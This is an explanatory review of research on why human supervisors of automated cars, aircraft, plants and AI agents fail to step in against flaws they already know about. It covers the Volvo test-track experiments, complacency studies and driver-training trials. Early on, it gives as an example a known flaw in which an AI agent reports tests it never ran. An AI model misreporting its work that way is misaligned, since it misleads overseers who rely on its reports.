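# Why human overseers who know a system's specific flaw still fail to intervene

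## What it takes to act on a known flaw

A person who supervises automation watches a machine do a task and steps in when it makes a mistake. Drivers supervise cars that steer and brake themselves on motorways, pilots supervise autopilots, and control-room operators supervise the software that runs chemical plants. Office workers have recently begun to supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as editing files or sending messages. These supervisors do little of the task by hand. Their remaining job is to intervene, which means stopping, overriding or correcting the system in time to prevent harm.

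Sometimes the supervisor already knows how the system will fail. For example, the car steers badly at one particular junction, or the AI agent reports tests that it never ran. This is a known flaw, and each later time the same supervisor encounters it is a recurrence. Supervisors still let known flaws through, even though recurrences should be the easy part of the job, since nobody has to imagine what might go wrong or guard against everything at once. In 2018, a driver in Mountain View, California, did not stop his car from steering into a barrier at a spot where he had complained about its steering before.

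Someone who knows about a system's flaw still has to do several separate things before acting on it, often after the system has worked well for a long time. The usual response to a known flaw is to warn people about it in a manual, a briefing or small print on a screen, on the assumption that anyone who knows about it will act when it appears.

### What automation leaves people to do

Most later work on the supervisor's position starts from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge describes a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", which come down to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

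People are bad at monitoring a display where very little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies going back to 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over manual control is also hard, because manual skills decay without use and the operator is likely to take over when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

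Bainbridge called it an impossible task to monitor a computer's decisions, because the computer is there to make better decisions than the operator who must judge whether they are acceptable. Knowing a specific flaw makes this somewhat easier, since the supervisor can identify at least one thing that counts as wrong. But the supervisor must still pay attention, and must also remember what they know about the flaw. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and that they will not remember much of what they learned in a classroom without practical exercises. If a flaw appears twice a year, the supervisor has only those two chances to practise responding to it. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

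Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper, and the half-hour limit comes from tasks in which unusually little happens, so it does not apply directly to a driver in traffic. Others have still extended her argument to new settings. The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation*, for example, applies it to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person monitors them.

Researchers call the supervisor's condition the out-of-the-loop problem. The loop is the engineer's control loop, in which a controller senses what a system is doing, adjusts it towards a goal and senses again. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to aviation research of the 1970s and 1980s. Pilots taken out of manual control by automation were slower to detect changes in how the controls behaved, and recovered less well, than pilots who had stayed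 in control.

The term then spread without an agreed meaning. Merat and colleagues, a working group from Europe, North America and Japan, disagreed among themselves about what the loop was, and settled on a definition based on physical control and monitoring. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. A supervisor whose car steers itself is therefore on the loop at best, and can fall out of it without moving.

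### Four grades of knowledge

To say that a supervisor "knew" about a flaw can mean quite different things. Take the car that drifts at one junction:

- Told: the driver has read or heard that the car may drift there.
- Trained: the driver has practised taking the wheel from a drifting car, in a simulator or on a test track.
- Seen: the driver was in the car when it drifted, and luck or somebody else prevented the harm.
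- Corrected: the driver took the wheel and put the car back in its lane.

If Bainbridge is right about memory, how a driver learned about the drift should matter a good deal. A warning only tells the driver that the drift exists, while training also teaches a response, though in a staged version of the event. A driver who has seen the drift knows what it looks like on an ordinary morning, and one who has corrected it has already been through the whole sequence once. More experience does not always make people safer, though, because an easy correction may teach the driver mainly that the drift is easy to correct.

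In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses were less complacent about the alarms afterwards, meaning that they checked them closer to as often as the failures warranted, and they overlooked fewer faults. They were no better at resisting the aid's wrong diagnoses. Seeing failures therefore helped more than being told about them, but apparently only with the kind of failure people had seen. The lack of improvement on wrong diagnoses is the weaker result, because a study of 24 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

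### Which kind of failure comes back

Bahner and colleagues measured two kinds of error that are easily confused. In an omission error, the aid fails to flag a real problem and the supervisor misses it too. In a commission error, the aid gives wrong advice and the supervisor follows it. Supervisors must look for a missed failure without any prompt, whereas wrong advice prompts them in the wrong direction. Automation bias covers both errors, and according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, neither training nor instructions prevent it.

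It also matters whether the maker disclosed the flaw. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a declared limitation, often one described in the car's manual, from a silent failure, in which the system is not working as intended. For example, if the manual warns that the car's sensors may not detect a stationary object in the lane, a car that drives straight at one has reached a declared limit and is behaving as designed. A silent failure would be a car that normally holds its lane but one day wanders out of it while the display shows nothing wrong.

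A declared limit and a silent failure can look identical to the driver, because the car may give no warning of either. The driver knows a declared limit as a general statement about a class of situations, and has to work out that what is ahead belongs to that class. A silent failure usually becomes a known flaw when it happens to someone, who then knows specific details such as the junction, the lane and a pull to the left. Those details are easier to match to the scene but cover fewer situations. Bainbridge recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because automatic control can mask a fault by compensating for it until the trend is past controlling.

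### Five steps from knowledge to intervention

When a known flaw returns, the supervisor has to get through five steps before the knowledge does any good.

1. Look. The driver is watching the road as the junction comes up.
2. Recognise the situation. The driver sees that this is the junction, or that the car has begun its usual drift.
3. Recall what the flaw implies, namely that the car will not straighten up by itself.
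4. Decide to step in, instead of giving the car another second to sort itself out.
5. Act in time, with hands on the wheel and the wheel turned before the car reaches the kerb.

A warning gives overseers the information they need to recall. It may prompt them to watch the system more closely for a while, but they still have to do the monitoring themselves, and the warning gives them no extra time to intervene.

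Nuclear safety analysts divide human action in a similar way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for estimating how likely staff are to fail at a safety-critical action. *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra) describes the functions such an action can require: detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, plus coordination where several teams work together. The action fails if any function it requires fails. The five steps above split understanding into recognising and recalling, because acting on a known flaw depends so much on memory. They omit coordination because a lone driver or the user of an AI agent has no other team to coordinate with.

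Time gets separate treatment in the NRC method, which combines two probabilities:

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

P is the chance that the whole action fails. P_c is the chance that people make a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding or executing even though they have enough time. P_t is the chance that the action takes longer than the situation allows. The stress of hurrying counts towards P_c because it makes errors more likely whether or not time runs out.

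Some invented figures show how the steps add up. Suppose a supervisor manages each of the first four steps on 90% of occasions and acts in time on 95%. No single step looks weak. The chance of getting through all five is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62

and the supervisor lets more than a third of recurrences go by. The NRC formula gives the same answer, with P_c at about 0.34, P_t at 0.05 and P at about 0.38. Perfect recall, which is roughly the most that a better warning could achieve by itself, would lift overall success only to 69%.

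The steps are not independent in practice, although the multiplication treats them as if they were. A tired driver looks less, recognises less and decides more slowly, so failures tend to fall on the same occasions, which raises the overall success rate. The supervisor would succeed on 90% of occasions if every failure fell within the same tenth of them, but on only 55% if no two failures coincided. Multiplying is exact when each figure is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier steps went well. Studies that test each step separately, on different people, do not provide such figures, so the 62% is not an estimate. The example shows only that a supervisor can perform respectably at every step and still perform poorly overall.

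### Why most of the evidence is indirect

An experiment to test all this would have people supervise a system, correct it when it fails in one specific way, and then face the same failure again some time later. Few researchers have run anything like it, and one likely reason is that a staged emergency surprises a participant only once.

Many experiments only tell people about a flaw before testing whether they act on it. The drivers whom Pipkorn and colleagues studied learned from written instructions or classroom training that the car might not cope with objects in its lane, then encountered such an object for the first time on a test track. In other experiments, people see the system fail but are later tested on a different failure. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey came closer to testing a recurring flaw by comparing people who encountered their first failure of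 a fault-management aid with people who encountered their second, though the second failure was not necessarily the same fault.

Accident reports describe real cases in which one person met the same flaw repeatedly, with real consequences, but they cover only the cases that ended badly. If a driver catches the drift at the junction every morning for a year and then misses it once, only the miss leads to a report. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), explains the problem with a story from the Second World War. Analysts had plotted the bullet holes on Allied aircraft that came back, and first proposed adding armour where the holes clustered. Abraham Wald reasoned that the armour belonged where there were no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not returned. Accident investigators have the reverse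 problem, because they study the losses and not the flights that landed safely because somebody stepped in.

The missing flights are numerous. Crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and usually do so without trouble. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the pilots' union ALPA, applies that share to worldwide jet data for 2007 to 2016, when there were about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. That gives about 126,000 flights with an intervention per accident. Holbrook and Null say human error is implicated in up to 80% of accidents, and dividing by 0.8 gives the union's figure of more than 157,000 interventions for every accident to which human error contributed.

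That ratio somewhat overstates what pilots achieve. Many of the malfunctions would not have ended in a crash if the crew had done nothing, and the figures don't show how many involved a flaw the crew already knew about. But even if only one intervention in a thousand averted an accident, crews would have averted about 157 accidents for every one that human error contributed to. Crews seldom report these interventions. Pilots and air traffic controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that adapting to routine disturbances is simply part of the job. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, goes further and calls the variability of human performance an indispensable asset on which most of the field's own remedies depend.

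An accident report can therefore help identify the step at which a supervisor who knew of the flaw went wrong, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because it leaves out the times when the driver took the wheel at the junction as needed.

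## Drivers who were told of a limit and did not expect it

Several teams have run experiments on the declared limits of driver-assistance systems. The researchers expose every driver to the same hazard, so they can count both those who take the wheel in time and those who do not. Most of the drivers belong to the "told" grade, meaning they knew of a limit but had never encountered it on the road.

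Many drivers who were told of a limit still expected the car to cope. This is an expectation mismatch, in which a person expects a system to handle a situation despite being told that it cannot. A driver may be able to repeat the warning correctly and still fail to predict that this car won't brake for that object.

### Thirty minutes behind a lead car

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides the fullest demonstration, reporting three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track near Gothenburg. All the drivers worked for Volvo Cars, but none developed automation or tested cars for a living. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself, held its speed and kept a constant gap to a robot-controlled lead car travelling at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. A safety driver rode along, and the drivers knew they could steer or brake at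 any time.

After the Volvo had driven very reliably for half an hour, the lead car swerved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a filled garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers had one earlier chance to see it, because a crest in the road about 11 seconds before the obstacle gave them a brief view until the lead car blocked it again.

The experiments differed mainly in what the drivers learned beforehand and in what the car did about the obstacle.

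| Experiment | Drivers | What they learned beforehand | Reminders during the drive | What the car did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | A short text that called the car self-driving and asked them to supervise it | None | Braked and stopped | 6 drivers steered |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the supervisor's role and the car's limitations | To watch the road | Nothing | 5 drivers hit the bag |
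| 3 | 60 | Half an hour of classroom training on specific limits, with videos | To watch the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel | Nothing | 16 drivers hit the bag or the inflatable car |

The drivers in the first experiment knew little about the system and supervised it badly. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Sixteen felt no impulse to step in, most often explaining that they trusted the car.

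For the second experiment, Victor and colleagues wrote a manual that made the driver responsible for safety, and added a display that prompted drivers to look ahead when they had looked away for too long. The very long glances disappeared. Halfway through the drive the car drifted slowly into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not stop it. A quarter of an hour later, five of the 16 drove into the bag. One of the five had almost steered, but thought the car would go round the bag, and told the interviewer that they "did not know that I should act on my own". Whatever was in the manual about limitations, this driver had not understood from it that they were responsible for avoiding a bag in the lane.

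That excuse is much weaker for drivers in the third experiment. Trainers told them that the system did not detect objects on the road, and described a case in which the car missed an obstacle and the driver had to brake or steer around it. Most of the drivers had this training between one day and two weeks before their drive. Sixteen of the 60 still crashed, eight into the bag and eight into the inflatable car.

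Victor and colleagues report that 21 out of 76 drivers (28%) crashed, which includes five crashes from the second experiment. The figure of 16 out of 60 (27%) is a better measure of what a warning achieves, because only those 60 drivers had an explicit lesson on the limit. With so few drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 39%.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it, a difference well within chance. Seven of those nine already had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before they hit the obstacle.

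### Watching the obstacle and waiting

To find out when drivers lost time, Pipkorn and colleagues returned to the videos of the 76 drivers whose car had not responded to the obstacle. They marked when each driver first looked visibly surprised, touched the wheel, began to steer and began to brake. One second before reaching the obstacle, all 55 drivers who avoided it had their hands on the wheel and had begun to steer. Among the 21 who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

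After the drive, each person rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Forty-six drivers gave high ratings and 30 gave middling or low ones. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group.

The high-trust drivers showed surprise about 7.6 seconds before the obstacle, slightly earlier than the low-trust drivers, who did so at about 7.3 seconds. But they typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. In terms of the five steps from knowledge to intervention, the high-trust drivers looked and saw that something was happening as early as the others, but were slower to decide to step in.

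In interviews, 20 of the 21 drivers who crashed (95%) said they had expected the automation to act, according to an analysis by Gustavsson and others that Pipkorn and colleagues cite. Roughly three-quarters said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to do something. "At first I thought, no it might handle this," one driver told Victor and colleagues.

Another driver explained this trust by saying that the car had braked behind the lead car all along and had made no mistakes so far. This inference was reasonable but wrong. The car could follow a moving vehicle that it had been tracking, but it could not detect a stationary object in its lane. From the driver's seat, both are things in front of the car. The driver had been told in one lesson that the car would not stop for such things, but had watched it apparently do so for thirty minutes.

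Victor and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two kinds of trust. Initial learned trust comes from instructions and reputation, while dynamic learned trust grows as people watch the system work. The researchers suggest that dynamic learned trust can override initial learned trust. If so, a warning is strongest when people first hear it and weakens with every uneventful trip.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how an expectation could delay a driver's hand movements. As a driver approaches a stationary object, the object appears to grow, an effect called looming. In their account, the brain constantly predicts the amount of looming, and the driver acts when what they see differs enough from that prediction. A driver who expects the car to brake accepts more looming before acting.

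The geometry makes such patience expensive. At a steady speed, an object's apparent size grows at a rate proportional to

1 / d²

where d is the distance to it. Very little seems to happen while the object is far away, and then a great deal happens at once. Going by the typical steering times, the obstacle was growing about three times as fast when a high-trust driver began to steer as when a low-trust driver did, since (1.9 / 1.1)² ≈ 3.

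However, 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle even though they expected the car to act. They tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although the difference did not meet Pipkorn and colleagues' strict threshold for significance. An expectation mismatch seems to delay the driver's response, but a driver who notices the obstacle early can still have time to avoid it.

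The trust ratings also need caution because the drivers gave them after the event. Drivers who had just hit a garbage bag without trying to avoid it had reason to say they had trusted the car, while those who had swerved around it had reason to say they had not. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. The timing data do not have this weakness, but they are not enough on their own to establish what the drivers expected.

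Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, trained 96 people in Virginia to expect either a lot or a little from a car's automated steering, regardless of what it could do. On public roads, the drivers with high expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel. The researchers then staged an emergency on a test track, either a sudden lane departure or a slow vehicle that came into view ahead. The training made no difference to how quickly drivers responded.

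Several of the drivers who met the slow vehicle were looking straight at it and did not brake. They said afterwards that they wanted to "see what the car would do". The cruise control was able to slow the car in that event, so waiting did no harm. Ordinary driving reinforces this habit because waiting usually turns out fine. When it doesn't, the driver finds out only after much of the time to act has passed.

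### How far the crash figures can be trusted

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had their eyes on the threat but lacked understanding. This is right about the last two seconds, when all but one of the 76 drivers watched the road throughout. It is less clearly right about the approach. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Trust may therefore have contributed to some crashes by giving drivers less reason to look.

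The experiments also do not establish that the drivers still knew the limit. The published procedure includes no quiz on the day of the drive, and some drivers had attended the class up to two weeks earlier. Many drivers said in interviews that they had expected the car to act, which suggests that they remembered the limit but did not believe it. However, drivers who had forgotten the limit would have said the same and behaved in much the same way.

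It is also impossible to work out how many crashes the classroom training prevented, because all 76 drivers whose car ignored the obstacle had received some instruction on the car's limitations. The 30 drivers with minimal instruction are not a fair comparison, because their car began to brake two seconds before impact, and even the low-trust drivers in the later experiments typically started to steer slightly after that point. Nobody can tell what those 30 would have done with another second. Perhaps half of them would have crashed, in which case the training did a great deal of good.

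Victor and colleagues also had no group that drove by hand, so the scene may have been hard for any driver. A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, suggests that automation accounts for some of the delay. Level 2 systems steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with such a system than when they drove themselves, and came closer to a collision.

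The artificial setting may have affected the results. The drivers knew they were in a study, with test staff in the car, and a few said hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. People might reasonably choose to drive over a bag of rubbish, and fewer would choose to hit a car, but the two obstacles produced the same number of crashes in the third experiment. Volvo's employees may also have trusted a Volvo more than other people would.

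Of the 60 drivers who had taken the class, 44 avoided the obstacle. Victor and colleagues say that these drivers did so easily, and take this as a sign that people cope well when they understand the system or do not overtrust it. So people who are warned of a limit can still supervise well. But the recent lesson, the empty road, the short drive and a display that alerted anyone who looked away all made supervision easier. A maker that relies on drivers to catch this fault would still have to plan for around a quarter of them to miss it.

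The most serious objection to applying this finding to specific known flaws is that the lesson was general. The class named objects on the road, but in a list that also included potholes, high kerbs, faint lane markings, road works, oncoming vehicles, pedestrians and animals. Someone who knows that the car pulls left at one particular junction has much less to work out. Some evidence suggests that a narrow warning works better. Bianchi Piccinini and others ran a simulator study of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep a gap to the vehicle in front. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) reports that drivers who knew the system does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. Their knowledge matched the event almost exactly, so they had little to infer.

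### Whether better teaching closes the gap

If people failed to intervene only because they had learned the system's limits badly, better instruction should fix the problem. *Should I take over?* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 28 people, who watched videos in a simulator of a partially automated car driving through a city. They pressed a button whenever they felt that the car could no longer cope and that they would take back control on a real road. One group had received specific information about what the system could and could not do, while the other had received none.

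The informed group were no better at deciding when to take over, even though they had read the same system descriptions that the researchers used to sort the videos into those that required a takeover and those that did not. Participants only had to press a button, so the experiment mainly tested whether they could recognise the situation, recall the limit and decide, and it required little physical skill. But a study of 28 people could easily miss a moderate benefit, and nobody was in any danger if they let a video run.

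The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, has since funded larger experiments. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, first taught 60 people about adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, and a motorway system that combined speed control with steering. Everybody watched a video on how these features worked and where they became unreliable. A third received no other training. Another third also learned how drivers contribute to the problem, such as by trusting the car too much. The rest had their answers to a knowledge test corrected and explained.

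Knowledge rose in all three groups. Corrections worked best, raising scores on adaptive cruise control from 62% to 91%, while the basic video alone raised them from 70% to 82%. The participants then drove through short scenes in a simulator, with instructions to switch a feature off once it reached a limit. They chose correctly 68% to 72% of the time, and the type of training made no significant difference.

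Drivers' responses varied widely between scenes. In heavy traffic, 98% switched off adaptive cruise control, and 92% responded correctly when the speed limit dropped. Only 48% switched off lane keeping on a road with faded lane lines, and only 43% switched off cruise control at a dark tunnel. Drivers who acted correctly usually did so after the system's limit had begun, and took about ten seconds on average.

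The results for faded lane lines come closest to showing that people can state a limit and still not act on it. After training, the three groups answered 87% to 92% of the lane-keeping questions correctly, but about half of the drivers left the feature on when the lines faded. Because the test also asked about buttons and dashboard symbols, a high score does not prove that a given driver knew about faded lines.

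Drivers also had a reason to leave the feature on, because Zhang and colleagues had programmed every system to keep working properly beyond its stated limit. They did this to find out whether drivers recognised the limit without a failure to prompt them. A few participants said afterwards that they had left the system on because they saw nothing wrong, which could count as an expectation mismatch or as common sense. Real cars often work beyond their declared limits too, and Zhang and colleagues note that this may lead drivers to trust them in places where they are unreliable. On a real road, drivers can also deal with faded lines by steering, without switching the system off, so the experiment probably understates how many would have coped.

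In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited another 60 people and varied how they were taught. Half learned from videos and half in a real car on a test track, and within each half some people watched a demonstration while others practised. Those who practised in the car used the features themselves while driving through a mock work zone and a sharp bend, which brings them close to the "trained" grade of knowledge. In one of the later simulator scenes, the cruise control failed to keep its distance from the car in front.

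Drivers learned more from training in the car than from a video, but again no type of training led to significantly better decisions about switching a system off. Lessons in the car may have helped in situations like those on the track, and videos may have helped across a wider range of situations, but Zhang and colleagues call both findings inconclusive.

Neither experiment included an untrained group, so the results show that no version of the training led to better decisions than the others, but not whether, or how much, training helped. The comparison between versions was also fairly weak. Corrections made the most difference to knowledge of adaptive cruise control, and even there the group that received them finished only nine percentage points ahead of the group with the basic video. An advantage that small might not change behaviour much even if knowledge mattered a great deal.

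Studies that included an untrained group have had mixed results on whether training helps. Boelhouwer and colleagues found no benefit. DeGuzman describes a simulator experiment by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey in which drivers who had learned about adaptive cruise control from an owner's manual took over fastest, followed by drivers with six months' experience of the system, then people with neither training nor experience. Telling people about limits therefore sometimes speeds up their response, but a substantial number still wait for the car to act.

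### Teaching the driver's job instead of the car's limits

In a thesis, DeGuzman questions whether lists of limits are the right thing to teach drivers. The lists are long, and Beggiato and others found that drivers tend to forget the limits they never encounter. In DeGuzman's survey, among people who had used driver-assistance systems, knowing more about the limits did not significantly change how much they trusted the systems or intended to rely on them.

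The way a system is presented can affect what drivers expect of it, even when they are told its limits. DeGuzman describes a study by Singer and Jenness in which everyone's training materials covered the same system and its limitations, but some people were given an optimistic description of it under the name "AutonoDrive" and others a more realistic one under the name "DriveAssist". The AutonoDrive group were more likely to think the system could handle situations beyond its abilities, and they spent more time with their hands off the wheel. The optimistic description seems to have given them a general impression of the car that learning its limitations did not correct.

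DeGuzman's alternative is responsibility-focused training, which drops the long list of limits and tells drivers that the systems are fallible, that they must always pay attention, and that they should never rely on the car to make an evasive manoeuvre. An online comparison with limitation-focused training showed few differences, although interviews suggested that the list of limits might discourage some newcomers from using the systems at all.

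DeGuzman and her supervisor, Birsen Donmez, found a clearer result in a simulator study, published as *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024). They compared the two kinds of training with no training, and gave every driver a monitoring system that reminded them to watch the road. Responsibility-focused training improved drivers' behaviour, but limitation-focused training did not. According to the thesis, drivers with responsibility-focused training took fewer long glances at a distracting task and took over earlier when a conflict threatened.

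One plausible explanation is that a limit is harder to use at the critical moment than the rule that evasive action is always the driver's job. To use a limit, drivers must recognise the situation, recall the limit, and believe it while the car is driving well. Drivers who have accepted the rule can skip these steps. They don't need to predict what the car will do about the bag, so a mistaken expectation about the car is less likely to delay them.

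Other results suggest that this is not a cure. The trainers in the Volvo class also told drivers that they were in charge, had to supervise at all times and had to intervene whenever necessary, yet 16 of those 60 drivers crashed. In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the group that learned about overtrust and inattention was no better than the others at choosing when to switch a feature off. Its drivers did hold their lane more steadily than the group that received corrections, which Zhang and colleagues think may reflect more cautious driving.

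A message about responsibility may work only when it is the main thing people hear, which would reconcile these findings. The Volvo class and the AAA training both taught it alongside a list of limits. It is equally possible that the benefit in DeGuzman's simulator was modest and that thirty minutes of faultless driving on a real track would have eliminated it.

In the simulator, DeGuzman and Donmez still found that specific knowledge had added benefits for events the training had covered. When a flaw has already been identified, the two approaches can be combined. If drivers are told only that the car sometimes drifts at the junction, they have to judge each morning whether it will drift that day. An instruction to steer through the junction themselves every time contains the same warning, and they can follow it without predicting what the car will do.

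## Attention, rare failures and the choice not to look

The drivers on the Gothenburg track had one task, and the obstacle was straight ahead of them. Many supervisors have several tasks at once, and a failure may appear on a gauge that nobody is watching. Someone who knows about a flaw can miss the failure by not looking, or look at the right gauge and still not notice that anything is wrong.

Checking too little is usually called complacency. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of the research, Gawron (2019) notes that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots, traces complacency to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The assumption is unjustified only if the supervisor should have checked more. Calling someone complacent therefore requires knowing how much checking would have been enough, but many experiments have only counted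 the failures that people missed.

### Four gauges and two other jobs

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a PC flight simulation. They manually kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold a set level, while automation monitored the engine gauges.

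*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 participants. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position. Usually a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When the automation failed, the light stayed green, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that the pointer had moved and press a key before the simulation reset the gauge.

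For half the participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the other half, it alternated between those two rates from block to block. Both groups had been about equally good at spotting faults when they did all three tasks by hand. Once the automation took over the gauges, the group with changing reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while the group with constant reliability caught far fewer. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

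Everyone in this experiment knew about the flaw, because the researchers had told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. The same kind of failure then recurred 20 to 70 times, depending on the group, before the automation shut off. Few other experiments have exposed the same person to a known flaw so often, although participants could not know which gauge would be affected next, or when.

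A participant who missed a fault also learned nothing from it, because the light stayed green and the pointer soon went back by itself. People who seldom looked at the gauges would have seen few failures, and could reasonably have concluded that failures were rare.

The people who missed faults were able to recognise them. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected faults very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, however reliable the automation was. Knowledge of the flaw and good eyesight were not enough when they also had to steer and pump fuel.

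In the 1992 report, participants whose automation missed seven faults per block did no better than those whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency mattered more than the failure rate. They suggested that people form an opinion of a consistent machine early and then stop revising it. But each constant rate had only about six participants, too few to rule out a real difference between the two rates.

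### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains both complacency and automation bias as problems of attention. When people have several tasks, they give most of their attention to the ones they do by hand and little to the automated one. As long as nothing seems to go wrong, they have no reason to change this. A supervisor who isn't checking the gauges will overlook a fault that the automation has missed, and will also have no readings to compare with the automation's advice when that advice is wrong.

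Attention can also fail after a person has looked. Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who call up information that contradicts an automated aid and still follow the aid, apparently because they never took the information in. In eye-tracking data, these people would appear to have checked.

Reports from real flights fit this account fairly well. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents in which somebody had lost track of the situation. Failure to monitor was the most common error, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation, a separate category, came up less often. But pilots wrote these reports themselves, and it is easier to admit being busy than trusting the autopilot too much.

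Removing other tasks does not always help, because attention also drifts when there is too little to do. Casner and Schooler studied pilots monitoring a flight and found that interruptions could cause them to miss events. But when nobody interrupted them, the pilots admitted to thinking about something unrelated up to half of the time, according to UCSB, Schooler's university, and missed 25% of the altitude crossings they were supposed to monitor. They tried to save their daydreaming for quiet moments, so they had some control over it, but evidently not enough to catch every crossing.

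### When failures are rare

Automation that misses at least one fault in eight is much less reliable than anything an airline would buy. Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) therefore tested people with only one failure in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks at once, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

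People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's single failure than at noticing engine faults when they monitored the engines by hand. More of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. The same was true of people doing the simple vigilance task, even though nothing competed for their attention. Only the people who did nothing but monitor the engines performed equally well early and late. Engine monitoring may have been just interesting enough to hold their attention. Since each person faced only one failure, the experiment tests how people handle a first failure, not a recurrence.

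People also miss things they are actively searching for when those things are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage for weapons. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff later found that people caught many of these errors themselves if they had a chance to correct their last answer, so some of the misses were probably hasty key presses. Wolfe and others found that the misses remained in harder searches, even with a chance to correct them. People could still tell a target from clutter about as well as when targets were common, but they were less willing to report one.

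Supervisors rarely have as much practice as these searchers. Wickens's *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* gives the example of a very rare failure that happens 0.1% of the time across all users and never to the typical individual. Someone who uses such a system once a day has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a failure, since 0.999 to the power of 365 is about 0.69. Most people who had been warned about the system would therefore have a year of experience that seemed to contradict the warning, compared with half an hour for the drivers in Gothenburg.

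### Wrong advice and missing advice

The participants in Parasuraman's simulation had to notice a problem without any prompt. Other systems fail by giving a wrong answer, which seems more dangerous. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared both kinds of failure in a simulated process plant. An aid helped people diagnose faults and was right on several trials in a row. Then, without warning, it gave one group no advice and another group the wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

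People who lost the advice took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. In earlier comparisons, people had expected one kind of error more than the other. This comparison was fairer because both came as a surprise, but that also means nobody in the experiment had a known flaw to look out for. A blank space where advice usually appears may also alert people that something is wrong, whereas the green light in Parasuraman's simulation suggested that nothing was. Missing advice could therefore do more damage when the supervisor cannot tell that it is missing.

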